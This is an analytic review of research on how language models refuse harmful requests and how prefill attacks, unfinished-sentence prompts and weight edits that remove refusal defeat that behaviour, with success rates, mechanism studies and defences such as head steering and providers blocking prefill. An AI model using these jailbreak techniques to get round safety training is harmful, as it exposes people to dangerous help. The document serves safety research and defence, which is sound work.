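After restating the task, Haiku still had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal with its next token. One word later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving instructions. The 5% figure counts only refusals that start at that exact token, so the two figures don't show that refusal was becoming more likely. But after Haiku named the first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until it reached a comma or the end of the sentence.

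At the start of the next sentence, harmful-request features combined with features that respond to new sentences to promote the word "However", which began the refusal. The researchers suggest that Haiku may already have been ready to refuse but needed to start a new sentence to do so.

The researchers tested the new-sentence features by setting them to zero. When they also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" but still refused, starting directly with "I". When they let the attention patterns change in response, Haiku kept complying.

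So these features' direct effect, which the graph captures, was on how Haiku worded its refusal. Whether it refused at all depended on how they affected attention, and attribution graphs don't trace how attention patterns form. The intervention is good evidence that something about a new sentence matters, but the explanation leaves out the mechanism. As a further check, the researchers discouraged sentence breaks in the answer, and the attack became somewhat more effective.

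This evidence comes from one prompt and one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and the researchers say they present the cases where their method worked. Small changes to the prompt also changed when Haiku refused. In some variants, it was very likely to refuse mid-sentence, straight after restating the task, so an unfinished sentence can make refusal less likely without preventing it.

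In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) found that the same kind of pressure can favour refusal. Haiku refused a puzzle-like request that only asked how to detect a bomb, describing it as a request about creating explosives. The graph suggested that the opening of the refusal pushed the model to name something it would normally refuse. When they strongly suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", the user's actual topic. Chen and Lindsey present this as preliminary work, but it suggests that the pressure is to finish whatever sentence has begun, harmful or not.

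### Harmful requests that stop in mid-sentence

A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, studied the same pressure on a larger scale. Kim, Park and Choi (2025), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, took 210 harmful questions and compared two versions of each. One was a complete question. The other broke off partway into a statement that answered it. Another model judged whether the continuation was harmful and whether a refusal followed. These are the results for four of the instruction-tuned models, with the more effective of two unfinished forms:

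| Model | Complete: harmful only | Complete: harmful, then refusal | Unfinished: harmful only | Unfinished: harmful, then refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 0% | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 2% | 12% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 3% | 41% | 26% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 8% | 5% | 32% | 21% |

In Gemma, about 87% of harmful continuations ended in a refusal, so the model usually stopped, but only after writing something harmful. In Llama, about 39% did. A grader that counted any response containing a refusal as safe would miss most of Gemma's failures.

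Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that most of the refusals began after the sentence had ended. They began even later when the prompt also told the model not to end its sentence. However, that instruction is a poor test of grammar's effect, because it may also act as an instruction not to refuse.

A bigger problem is that the effect can depend on the chat format, which uses control tokens to separate the user's turn from the model's. Without these tokens, a chat model is just continuing a document, and unfinished sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 32.9% to 57.9%. With them, the rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%, so the first result is weak evidence of how Llama behaves in an ordinary conversation. In Qwen3-4B, the effect remained with the chat format, with rates of 42.4% for complete questions and 65.5% for unfinished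 ones.

The absolute rates are also too high. The 2026 study counted any harmfulness score above zero as a success, although under the judge's instructions a score of up to 0.2 means the response contains no harmful content. With a cut-off of 0.5, the average rates fell from 26.4% to 13.8% for complete questions and from 38.4% to 25.0% for unfinished ones. The gap between the two hardly changed, and human graders also found a gap.

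Unfinished sentences raised the rate of harmful answers when their endings called for a method, but some endings that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction lowered it below the rate for complete questions. Pressure to finish the sentence doesn't explain this by itself, since it should have raised the rate for every ending. It seems to matter whether the most natural way to finish the sentence is harmful.

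The team also found neurons whose activity correlated with the end of a sentence and doubled that activity in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Immediate refusals became more common, as expected if the end of a sentence gives the model a chance to refuse. Quadrupling the activity produced unrelated text. Amplifying a second set of neurons, associated with instructions to keep writing, increased harmful continuations. But it also made the model refuse less on XSTest, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, including on safe prompts it had wrongly refused before. These neurons may therefore suppress refusal in general and have no special connection to finishing a sentence.

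### Does an unfinished sentence delay refusal?

The Haiku and KAIST results suggest a common hypothesis: once a model has begun a grammatical unit, pressure to complete it delays refusal until the unit ends. A strict version gives the race model an uneven stop time. Suppose refusal can begin only at sentence boundaries, at tokens $b_1 < b_2 < \cdots$. A model that recognises harm at token $r$, and needs at least $s$ more tokens to refuse, begins its refusal at

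$$B(r+s) = \min\{b_i : b_i \ge r+s\}.$$

Suppose $s$ is five tokens and the first sentence ends at token 25. In the ordinary race, recognition at token 3 leads to refusal at token 8, and recognition at token 18 leads to refusal at token 23. Under the strict hypothesis, both lead to refusal at token 25, so recognising harm 15 tokens earlier does not bring the refusal forward. A model like this would have to finish the sentence before refusing, unlike Logan's typists, who could stop partway through a word.

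The strict version, in which a model can refuse only at a boundary, is almost certainly false. Haiku sometimes refused in mid-sentence. In the 2025 KAIST study, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to refuse unfinished requests produced harmful continuations at most about 1% of the time. Both studies fit a weaker version, in which a model can refuse anywhere but is more likely to do so at a boundary.

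There is fairly good evidence that a model's tendency to continue text competes with its tendency to refuse. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified separate attention heads that promote each tendency in two 7-billion-parameter models, and changed the rate of harmful answers by amplifying one group or the other. Their experiments don't show that sentence boundaries have a special role. The evidence for such a role is suggestive at best, and consists of one prompt in Haiku and a statistical pattern in small models that partly depends on the chat format.

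Another, simpler explanation for the pattern in the small models is that they may never have learned to refuse in the middle of a sentence. Refusals nearly always open with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which normally begins a sentence. If developers train models almost entirely on such refusals, most refusals will follow a full stop whatever the reason for the delay. A model might also refuse at the end of a sentence because more harmful text has appeared by then than in the middle, which makes the harm easier to recognise.

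Moving the sentence boundary would help separate these explanations. Researchers could take one harmful answer, cut it at several points where the sentence could grammatically end, and resample from each point with and without a full stop. If the full stop raised the refusal rate while the preceding words and the harm signal stayed the same, the boundary itself would be responsible. They could then add the first words of a refusal that fits into the unfinished sentence. If the model readily completed it, grammar would be less of an obstacle than the model's tendency to refuse only in new sentences.

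## Why do supplied openings and continuation prompts defeat refusal?

An unfinished sentence in the user's message makes the model more likely to complete it, but the model still generates the first word of its own answer. A prefill supplies that word and usually several more, so the model can refuse only after them, where refusals rarely begin.

### Skipping the positions where refusal is likely

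Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for software developers, gives a harmless example of a prefill. The developer asks a multiple-choice question and supplies the start of the answer, ending with an opening bracket, so the model's next token is almost certain to be a letter.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe this formally. A model that receives a request $x$ normally draws its first token from $P(\cdot \mid x)$. If someone supplies the first $k$ tokens, $\hat y_1$ to $\hat y_k$, the first token that the model chooses for itself is

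$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k).$$

When the first $k$ tokens of a response are supplied, the request and the weights stay the same, but the model never samples from its distributions for those tokens. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training has most of its effect on those distributions.

To see how much this can matter, let $h_t$ be the chance that a refusal begins at token $t$ if none has begun earlier. The chance of a refusal within $n$ tokens is

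$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t).$$

Suppose a model that has not yet refused has a 0.95 chance of starting to refuse at the first token, 0.02 at each of the next three and 0.001 at each of the 96 after that. The probability that it gets through all 100 tokens without refusing is $0.05 \times 0.98^3 \times 0.999^{96} \approx 0.043$, so it refuses about 96% of the time. If someone supplies the first four tokens, only the last factor, about 0.91, remains, and the refusal rate drops to about 9%.

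This calculation assumes that the later chances are the same whoever wrote the opening, but the wording of the opening could easily change them. The figure of 0.001 is also subject to a selection effect, because it would have to come from answers the model began itself, mostly to requests it was inclined to answer. When a model always refuses a request at the first token, its ordinary answers contain no information about what it would do at token 5.

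The chance that the model starts to refuse could be much higher at the first token after the supplied opening. If it were 0.5 at token 5 and 0.001 at each later token, the model would refuse about 55% of the time after four supplied tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat may be closer to this case, since it gave harmful answers to only 42% of Qi and colleagues' requests after five supplied tokens.

Ordinary safety tests can easily miss the weakness, because a model that usually refuses will rarely write such an opening by itself.

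### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested prefills on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of prefill and five versions of each, for 115 attempts per request. Two guard models graded the answers without seeing the prefills. An attempt succeeded only if both graders counted the answer as harmful and one of them also rated it at least 0.8 out of 1 for how much it would help someone do harm.

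The team reports two success rates. The first uses the most effective kind of opening for each model and counts a request as a success if any of the five versions of that opening worked. By this measure, the rate was over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The second counts a request as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked. That rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models, and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also often exceeded 90%, though most of them already had high rates without a supplied opening.

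These figures count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, which raises them a great deal. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 14% of the time, and at least one of 115 would succeed 97% of the time. The rates therefore measure how often a persistent attacker could succeed, and are a poor estimate of how often a single prefill works.

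For a fair comparison, the team also made 115 attempts per request without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefills could raise that share by at most 17 percentage points. A success rate of only 1.5% per attempt would produce the 83% figure if the chance were the same for every request. Prefills made a much clearer difference for Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models, which refused most reliably without them.

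Larger models were no safer on the 115-attempt measure. Within most families the success rate was similar at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable. However, this measure barely separates models near the top of its scale. A model that complied on 4% of attempts and one that complied on 12% would both score above 99%. Size may therefore affect the success rate of single attempts in ways this comparison can't detect.

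Most of the reasoning models in the study write out their reasoning before the final answer, and Struppek and colleagues usually supplied the start of that reasoning. When an attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful content typically appeared in the reasoning, and the model often refused only in its final answer, after the delivery point. The team still counted these attacks as successes because the reasoning already contained well-organised instructions or working code.

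Prefills in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with all 115 attempts, because the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the prefill instead began the final answer, leaving the model no chance to reason, the rate was at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all kinds of opening. It might therefore also make more mistakes on a harmful request that requires careful thought.

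For comparison, the team tested "abliterated" versions of three models, whose weights had been edited to remove refusal, much as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. With five attempts and no prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to 78% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. Prefill attacks succeeded about as often when the attacker could try every kind of prefill.

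The quality of the answers differed, though. A judge model chose the abliterated answers over the prefilled ones in 86% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but chose the prefilled answers in 87% for GPT-OSS. The prefilled Qwen3-Next answers often had less detail, so an opening can meet the grader's standard for success and still produce a less detailed answer than removing refusal would. Nobody checked whether any of the harmful answers were factually correct.

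### The same words in a different turn

A success rate doesn't explain what changes inside the model, so Deng and colleagues compared two prompts that contain the same words in different places. Both include a harmful request and a short phrase that begins a helpful answer. In the clean prompt, the phrase is part of the user's message, and the models usually refuse. In the jailbreak prompt, the phrase comes after the marker that ends the user's turn, so it becomes a prefill.

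Moving the phrase substantially raised the attack success rate in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the phrase's effect on refusal depends on where it appears. But the move changes two things at once. It puts the phrase in the model's own turn, and it prevents the model from writing the first word of that turn.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers used path patching. This method runs the model on both prompts, copies one head's output from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction for the next token changes. Each head's score is

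$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}).$$

The first term measures how far the moved phrase shifts the prediction. The second measures how much of that shift remains after patching, so a high score should mean that the head accounts for much of the shift.

The paper describes copying from the jailbreak run into the clean run. In that direction, a head with no influence would leave the clean prediction unchanged, reduce the second term to zero and get the highest possible score. The paper's reading of the scores makes sense only if the copying went the other way, so the description probably has the direction reversed. The later tests change the heads directly, so their results don't depend on this score.

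In Llama-2, averaged over 100 prompts, most heads made little difference, except mainly for some in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of 32. Deng and colleagues then set the ten highest-scoring heads to zero one at a time. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head. If it succeeded less often, they called it a continuation head. The names describe the effect of removing a head and don't establish what the head computes.

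The researchers also multiplied the heads' outputs by five. With three heads of each kind, the attack success rates on Llama-2 were:

| Change to Llama-2 | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 26% | 58% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16% | 16% |
| Safety heads set to zero | 34.0% | 38% | 75% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63% | 92% |
| Continuation heads set to zero | 11.2% | 20% | 44% |
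| Random heads set to zero | 15.6% | 25% | 58% |

The two groups clearly have opposite effects, and the results for random heads show that not every disturbance has such an effect. Scaling in Qwen gave the same pattern. Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises because the model's tendency to continue text competes with its safety training.

The table is stronger evidence that continuation and refusal compete than that these heads cause the jailbreak. Without the three continuation heads, the attack still succeeded at least 70% as often as before on every test set. Either many other components must help continue the answer, or something besides continuation must be suppressing refusal. Multiplying a head's output by five takes the model well outside its normal range, so the large increases show what the heads can do but not what they do in an ordinary prefill attack.

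### Recognition in one model, refusal in the other

A safety head could help the model recognise harm or help it refuse. Deng and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test. In this version, recognising harm should favour the answer "Yes", and a push towards refusal words should favour "No". They then varied the strength of the safety heads and recorded how often the model identified requests as harmful:

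| Strength of safety heads | Llama-2, harmful requests | Llama-2, harmless requests | Qwen2.5, harmful requests | Qwen2.5, harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 51.5% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| × 3 | 94.6% | 1.0% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| × 5 | 96.2% | 2.0% | 44.6% | 0.0% |

In Llama-2, the safety heads seem to help the model recognise harmful requests. The model lost much of this ability when the heads were removed and improved when they were strengthened. A general bias towards "Yes" wouldn't explain this well, since the model rarely called harmless requests harmful, whatever the strength of the heads.

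Qwen2.5 recognised harmful requests just as often without its safety heads, so it doesn't need them for this task. Strengthening them made it give the correct "Yes" less often. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads drive refusal, which would push the model towards "No" or stop it from answering. That is plausible, but extreme scaling might also have damaged the model and made it fail the test. The harmless requests can't rule this out, because the rate of "Yes" answers for them was already zero.

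So the same kind of opening may interfere with recognition in one model and with refusal in another. The test doesn't establish this, because the researchers asked about harm in a separate prompt without a supplied opening and did not measure whether a prefill made Llama-2 worse at recognising harm.

### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues used the two groups of heads to build a defence, Head Competition Steering. For every new token, it runs the model three times: once normally, once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads. It then combines the token scores:

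$$z = z_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}}).$$

If a token that begins a refusal scores 2 points higher in the safety run than in the continuation run, and $\alpha$ is 3, its score rises by 6. The researchers multiplied the heads' outputs by 3 and used an $\alpha$ of 3 for Llama-2 and 2 for Qwen2.5.

Three runs per token make the method expensive. The team therefore trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered one, a process called distillation, so that the copy needs only one run. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model for safety in the usual way. JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct give attack success rates here, while MMLU measures general knowledge and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions:

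| Model | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, unmodified | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 8% | 10% | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| Llama-2, steered | 11% | 10% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-2, distilled | 9% | 12% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5, unmodified | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 18% | 11% | 70.6% | 59.2% |
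| Qwen2.5, steered | 9% | 7% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 8% | 5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

Steering made both models much safer against this attack, but Qwen2.5's IFEval score fell by 10.9 percentage points. Steering with random heads still lowered its score by 7.4 points and made it hardly any safer. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from combining three sets of scores rather than from the safety heads. Distillation removed nearly all of the loss. The researchers suggest that intervening at every token makes the output less stable, and that distillation transfers the safer behaviour without this side effect.

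The safety figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The team chose $\alpha$ by comparing results on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the same two sets it used for the final test. It also tested the defence only against the kind of attack it had used to find the heads. Neither MMLU nor IFEval measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a method that amplifies refusal could easily cause such refusals.

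All the experiments cut off responses after 32 tokens, on the grounds that a model usually shows early on whether it will refuse. But in one of the paper's examples, the unmodified Qwen2.5 warns against hacking and describes its information as educational, and harmful instructions could easily follow after the cut-off. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for larger ones.

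### A head start, a missing position or a weaker signal?

The race model fits poorly with how GPT-OSS responds to a prefill. In that model, a prefill could give the go process a head start, so that the answer reaches harmful content before the stop process finishes, but the refusal should still arrive late. GPT-OSS's harmful answers after a prefill averaged 1,754 tokens. Models usually refuse a plain request within the first few tokens, and a stop process that fast would have ended these answers much earlier. The late refusals from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models fit the race model better, but they came when the reasoning ended and the final answer began, which suggests that the change of stage mattered more than the number of tokens.

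This pattern better fits the idea that refusal normally begins at the start of an answer, which a prefill occupies. A model that has already written harmful reasoning gets another chance to refuse when it starts its final answer. GPT-OSS refused most requests when it had that chance and very few when the prefill began the answer itself. The idea also explains why Deng and colleagues' phrase was much less harmful in the user's message, where it left the start of the model's turn free.

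The wording of the opening also matters, which suggests that losing the starting position is not the whole explanation. Struppek and colleagues compared openings across six models. Every opening occupied the start of the model's turn, but a general promise to help had an average success rate of 20%, a promise that named the subject of the request reached 47%, and the most effective kind of opening reached 74%. Differences in length might account for part of the gap, since the team did not match the openings for length.

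Openings made of reversed or broken-up text were among the least effective. This is weaker evidence that wording matters, because a model might treat such text as noise and start its answer afresh, returning to the point where refusal is likely.

Models can also refuse after the first position in a response. Llama-2 gave no harmful help within 32 tokens on 84% of the AdvBench requests, even though the supplied phrase had already begun the answer. In some of Deng and colleagues' examples, the model refuses straight after the phrase, in the middle of a sentence, which is further evidence against a strict rule that models have to finish a sentence before they refuse.

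The remaining possibility is that the opening weakens the stop signal. It can't change the model's internal states at the positions of the request, but it could make the model less likely to turn those states into a refusal. Path patching provides some evidence for this by identifying heads whose output differs between the two placements of the phrase and affects the next token. Strengthening the safety heads provides only weak evidence, because a stronger signal can restore refusal even if the opening had not weakened it.

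A combination of two effects is probably the best explanation. The supplied opening removes the position where refusal is most likely, which deletes the early factors in the formula for $h_t$. Its wording also changes the chance of refusal at the remaining positions, which changes the later factors.

Researchers could measure the two effects separately by supplying openings of equal length, some compliant and some neutral, and estimating the chance of refusal at each of the next few tokens. If refusal were equally rare after both, the lost position would explain most of the effect. If refusal were much more common after the neutral openings, the wording would. Struppek and colleagues list the length and structure of prefills among the questions for future research.

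### Withdrawing prefill from interfaces

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reject any request that ends in a partly written answer, called a prefill. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer accept a prefill at the end of a conversation, while earlier models still do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that such a request returns an error on the company's newest models.

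Anthropic gives as its reason that the models are now capable enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks. Developers had used prefills to set the format of an answer and skip introductory remarks. They had also used them to get around unnecessary refusals, so the same technique could correct a model that refused too much.

OpenAI's staff have been more direct about safety. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, one poster rules out prefill because it bypasses some of the models' safety training. According to Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, the poster is an OpenAI engineer. Ted Sanders, in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, also says OpenAI disables prefill for safety, even though customers like the control it offers.

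Sanders suggested that Anthropic and the other major providers should disable prefill too. Someone apparently from Anthropic replied that the company allowed it partly because it considered its Constitutional Classifiers robust to prefill. These are separate models that screen requests and answers, so they don't depend on the chat model refusing.

Google also seems to be blocking supplied openings. According to EvoLink (2026), a vendor's guide for developers, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reject requests that end in the model's turn, and Google will apply the same rule to later models.

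These restrictions are part of the interface and don't change the model. Do found that OpenAI's interface blocked prefills for GPT-4o, while Microsoft's Azure accepted them for the same model through a proxy. Amazon's Bedrock blocked them, and Google's Vertex AI accepted them for some models but not others. A developer who relies on the restriction therefore has to check each service.

Users can still ask a model to begin its answer with particular words, but the model has to write those words itself and can refuse instead. Deng and colleagues' clean prompts closely resembled such requests, and the models usually refused them.

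No such restriction can protect an open-weight model from the people who run it. They assemble the sequence of tokens themselves, so they can write the start of the answer as easily as the request. According to Do, common programs for running open-weight models don't block prefills by default, and anyone who runs such a program can remove a block that someone else added. Struppek and colleagues point out that users can also remove separate filters that check the output, so the resistance has to be in the model's weights. Even that would not stop someone who can edit the weights, since editing them to remove refusal was about as effective in the FAR.AI tests as trying every kind of prefill.

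## At what point do reasoning models settle on refusing or complying?

A supplied opening occupies the position where a chat model is most likely to refuse. A reasoning model normally reaches that position much later, because it first writes out its thinking, sometimes for thousands of tokens. Researchers call this text the trace. A short closing template of fixed tokens marks its end, and then the final answer begins. If refusing depends on recognising a harmful request before the output commits the model to comply, the extra length should help the model refuse.

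Three studies have tried to find when a reasoning model settles on refusing or complying. Their main results differ on whether this happens before the thinking starts, in the first sentence of the thinking, or at the template that closes it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things, often in different models.

### Predicting the outcome from the first thinking token

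Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests and up to 6,750 harmless ones. They chose difficult test sets in which most of the harmful requests used jailbreak techniques and most of the harmless ones sounded risky enough to provoke mistaken refusals. Each model answered each request once. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four guard models classified it as one.

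The team trained a probe on the model's final-layer state at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. The probe's AUC was 0.84 to 0.95, where chance is 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%.

A control probe used only the text of the first thinking token. With harmful and harmless requests pooled, its AUC was 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the probe on the hidden state. The first token's text therefore predicts little about the outcome, and the information the hidden-state probe uses must come mainly from the prompt.

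The control doesn't show what information the probe uses from the prompt. The probe might partly detect topics or datasets that the model tends to refuse. GPT-OSS complied with 23% of the requests in one harmful set and 45% in the other. Knowing only which set a request came from would give an AUC of about 0.59, so the dataset explains little of the result. Topic could explain more. A classifier trained on the full prompt text would be a useful further control.

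Ri and colleagues also trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. Prediction was poor through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. The poor early prediction is partly unavoidable, because an early position has no access to the rest of the request. The result is consistent with evidence that models register harm in the middle of a request, since a model can register harm before it settles on refusing, as in the medical study by Hauke and colleagues.

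The position of the signal within the trace is harder to interpret. To measure how well the states separate eventual refusals from eventual compliance, the team compared the distance between the two group averages with the spread inside the groups:

$$J = \frac{\lVert \mu_R - \mu_C \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_W}.$$

In every model, $J$ was high at the first thinking token, low through the middle of the trace and high again at the end. Traces usually begin and end with similar wording but differ more in the middle, which increases the spread $\Sigma_W$ and lowers $J$ even if the refusal signal is just as strong. The low values in the middle therefore don't necessarily mean that the signal weakens there.

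### Predictable requests and fixed outcomes

The state at the first thinking token depends only on the prompt and that token, so it is identical in any two runs that answer the same request and start with the same token. The probe therefore makes the same prediction for both runs, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. Its success must come almost entirely from differences between requests.

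Suppose a model refuses each request in one half of a dataset in 90% of runs, and each request in the other half in 10% of runs. A probe that could only tell the two halves apart would predict refusal with a balanced accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90, about what Ri and colleagues found, even though no request had a fixed outcome.

An early signal can still influence what follows. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that, before a reasoning model had written anything, a probe could often predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering activations along the direction of this decision changed the model's choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Ri and colleagues read the first-token state but did not alter it, so their result on refusal is predictive, not causal.

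### How much changes after the first fifth of the thinking?

To find out how much the later thinking matters, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they made the model answer eight times. If a share $q$ of these answers refuse, the measure is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is zero when all the answers have the same outcome and one when they split evenly. They call its average over traces the continuation variance. With only eight answers per cut, fair coin tosses would average 0.875.

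The continuation variance was below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. If every trace had the same variance, 0.2 would mean that about 95% of answers agreed. But this figure is an average, so the outcome could still have been highly uncertain for a minority of traces.

Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. Their measure can't establish this by itself, because it has the same value for $q$ and $1-q$. A model that always complied when its trace was cut at 20% and always refused after the full trace would score zero at both points. The model also had to answer immediately after each cut, without further thinking. The experiment therefore shows only that a fifth of the trace is usually enough to make an immediate answer predictable.

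A more direct test compares answers with thinking turned on and off. The team sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful, and thinking reversed it for the rest.

Thinking did not make any of the four models consistently better at telling harmful from harmless requests. It tended to make Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply with more requests of both kinds, and GPT-OSS refuse more of both. Forcing the models to think past the point where they would have stopped made little further difference.

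In three of the four models, a longer delay before the answer tended to produce fewer refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race, where a longer delay should produce more. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the related problem that strengthening a model's reasoning can itself make the model misaligned.

### Does visible deliberation change the decision?

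A reasoning trace can read like a debate, with one sentence raising a safety concern and the next giving a reason to help. Ri and colleagues tested whether such switches affect the answer. They took four traces for each of 500 requests and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once.

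For each change, the team cut the trace once before it and once after it, and sampled 100 answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at most 5% or at least 95% of the answers from the earlier cut were refusals. The outcome was already locked before 73% to 77% of the changes. Between 71% and 92% of all changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers.

Most of the visible wavering seems to have little effect on whether the model refuses. In the 8% to 29% of cases where the effect was significant, the refusal rate nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested.

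The measured share of ineffective changes may be too high. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a wrong label can record a change of side that never happened, which would then count as ineffective. The model also had to answer immediately after each cut, so the test would miss a sentence that affected the answer only by redirecting later thinking.

The figure of about 74% of changes occurring where the outcome is locked should be compared with the share of all sentences where it is locked. If that share were 90%, changes would be more frequent while the outcome was still open. That would be a sign of useful deliberation, even though most changes came too late to affect the outcome.

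### When the opening sentence decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi were interested in requests that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. They gave four models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, sampled several traces for each and several answers from each trace, up to 25 answers per request. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed and convincing harmful answer. This table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first across all answers to a request and then across answers that share a trace:

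| Model | Same request | Same request and trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first two are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Holding the trace fixed roughly halved the variation in these models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace causally influences refusal.

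Some of the reduction may be a statistical artefact, because a standard deviation from five answers tends to be smaller than one from 25. If one answer in 20 differed at random, this effect would nearly halve the average standard deviation. But it can't explain the drop in GPT-OSS or some individual cases. For one request to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the five traces had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any trace.

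For their sentence-by-sentence test, the researchers chose requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, because if every trace ends in refusal, there is no point at which the outcomes diverge. They resampled after every sentence of each chosen trace. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome could be settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS, it developed more gradually over the trace. Because they selected requests with varying outcomes, the test shows where the outcome settles when it varies, but not how often it varies.

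They then started the model's thinking with different opening sentences that the distilled Llama model had written for the same request, and generated 15 continuations from each. For a request to create a hoax that would cause panic, two openings described what the user was asking for, and every continuation scored 0. In two others, the model took up the task as its own, and the continuations averaged 0.60 and 0.77. In the distilled Qwen model, the first pair of openings scored 0 and the second pair scored 1.

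Very small differences in wording could matter, as average scores in the distilled Llama model ranged from 0.32 to 0.98 across four nearly identical openings for another request. The lower averages came from a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, so even in these chosen cases the first sentence didn't always determine whether the model refused or complied.

This experiment is causal because the researchers changed only the opening sentence. The transfer from Llama to Qwen may occur because the two models share a teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may imitate the form of deliberation without all of its function, which would make them poor guides to other reasoning models. The researchers can't separate this explanation from the difference in size between GPT-OSS and the distilled models.

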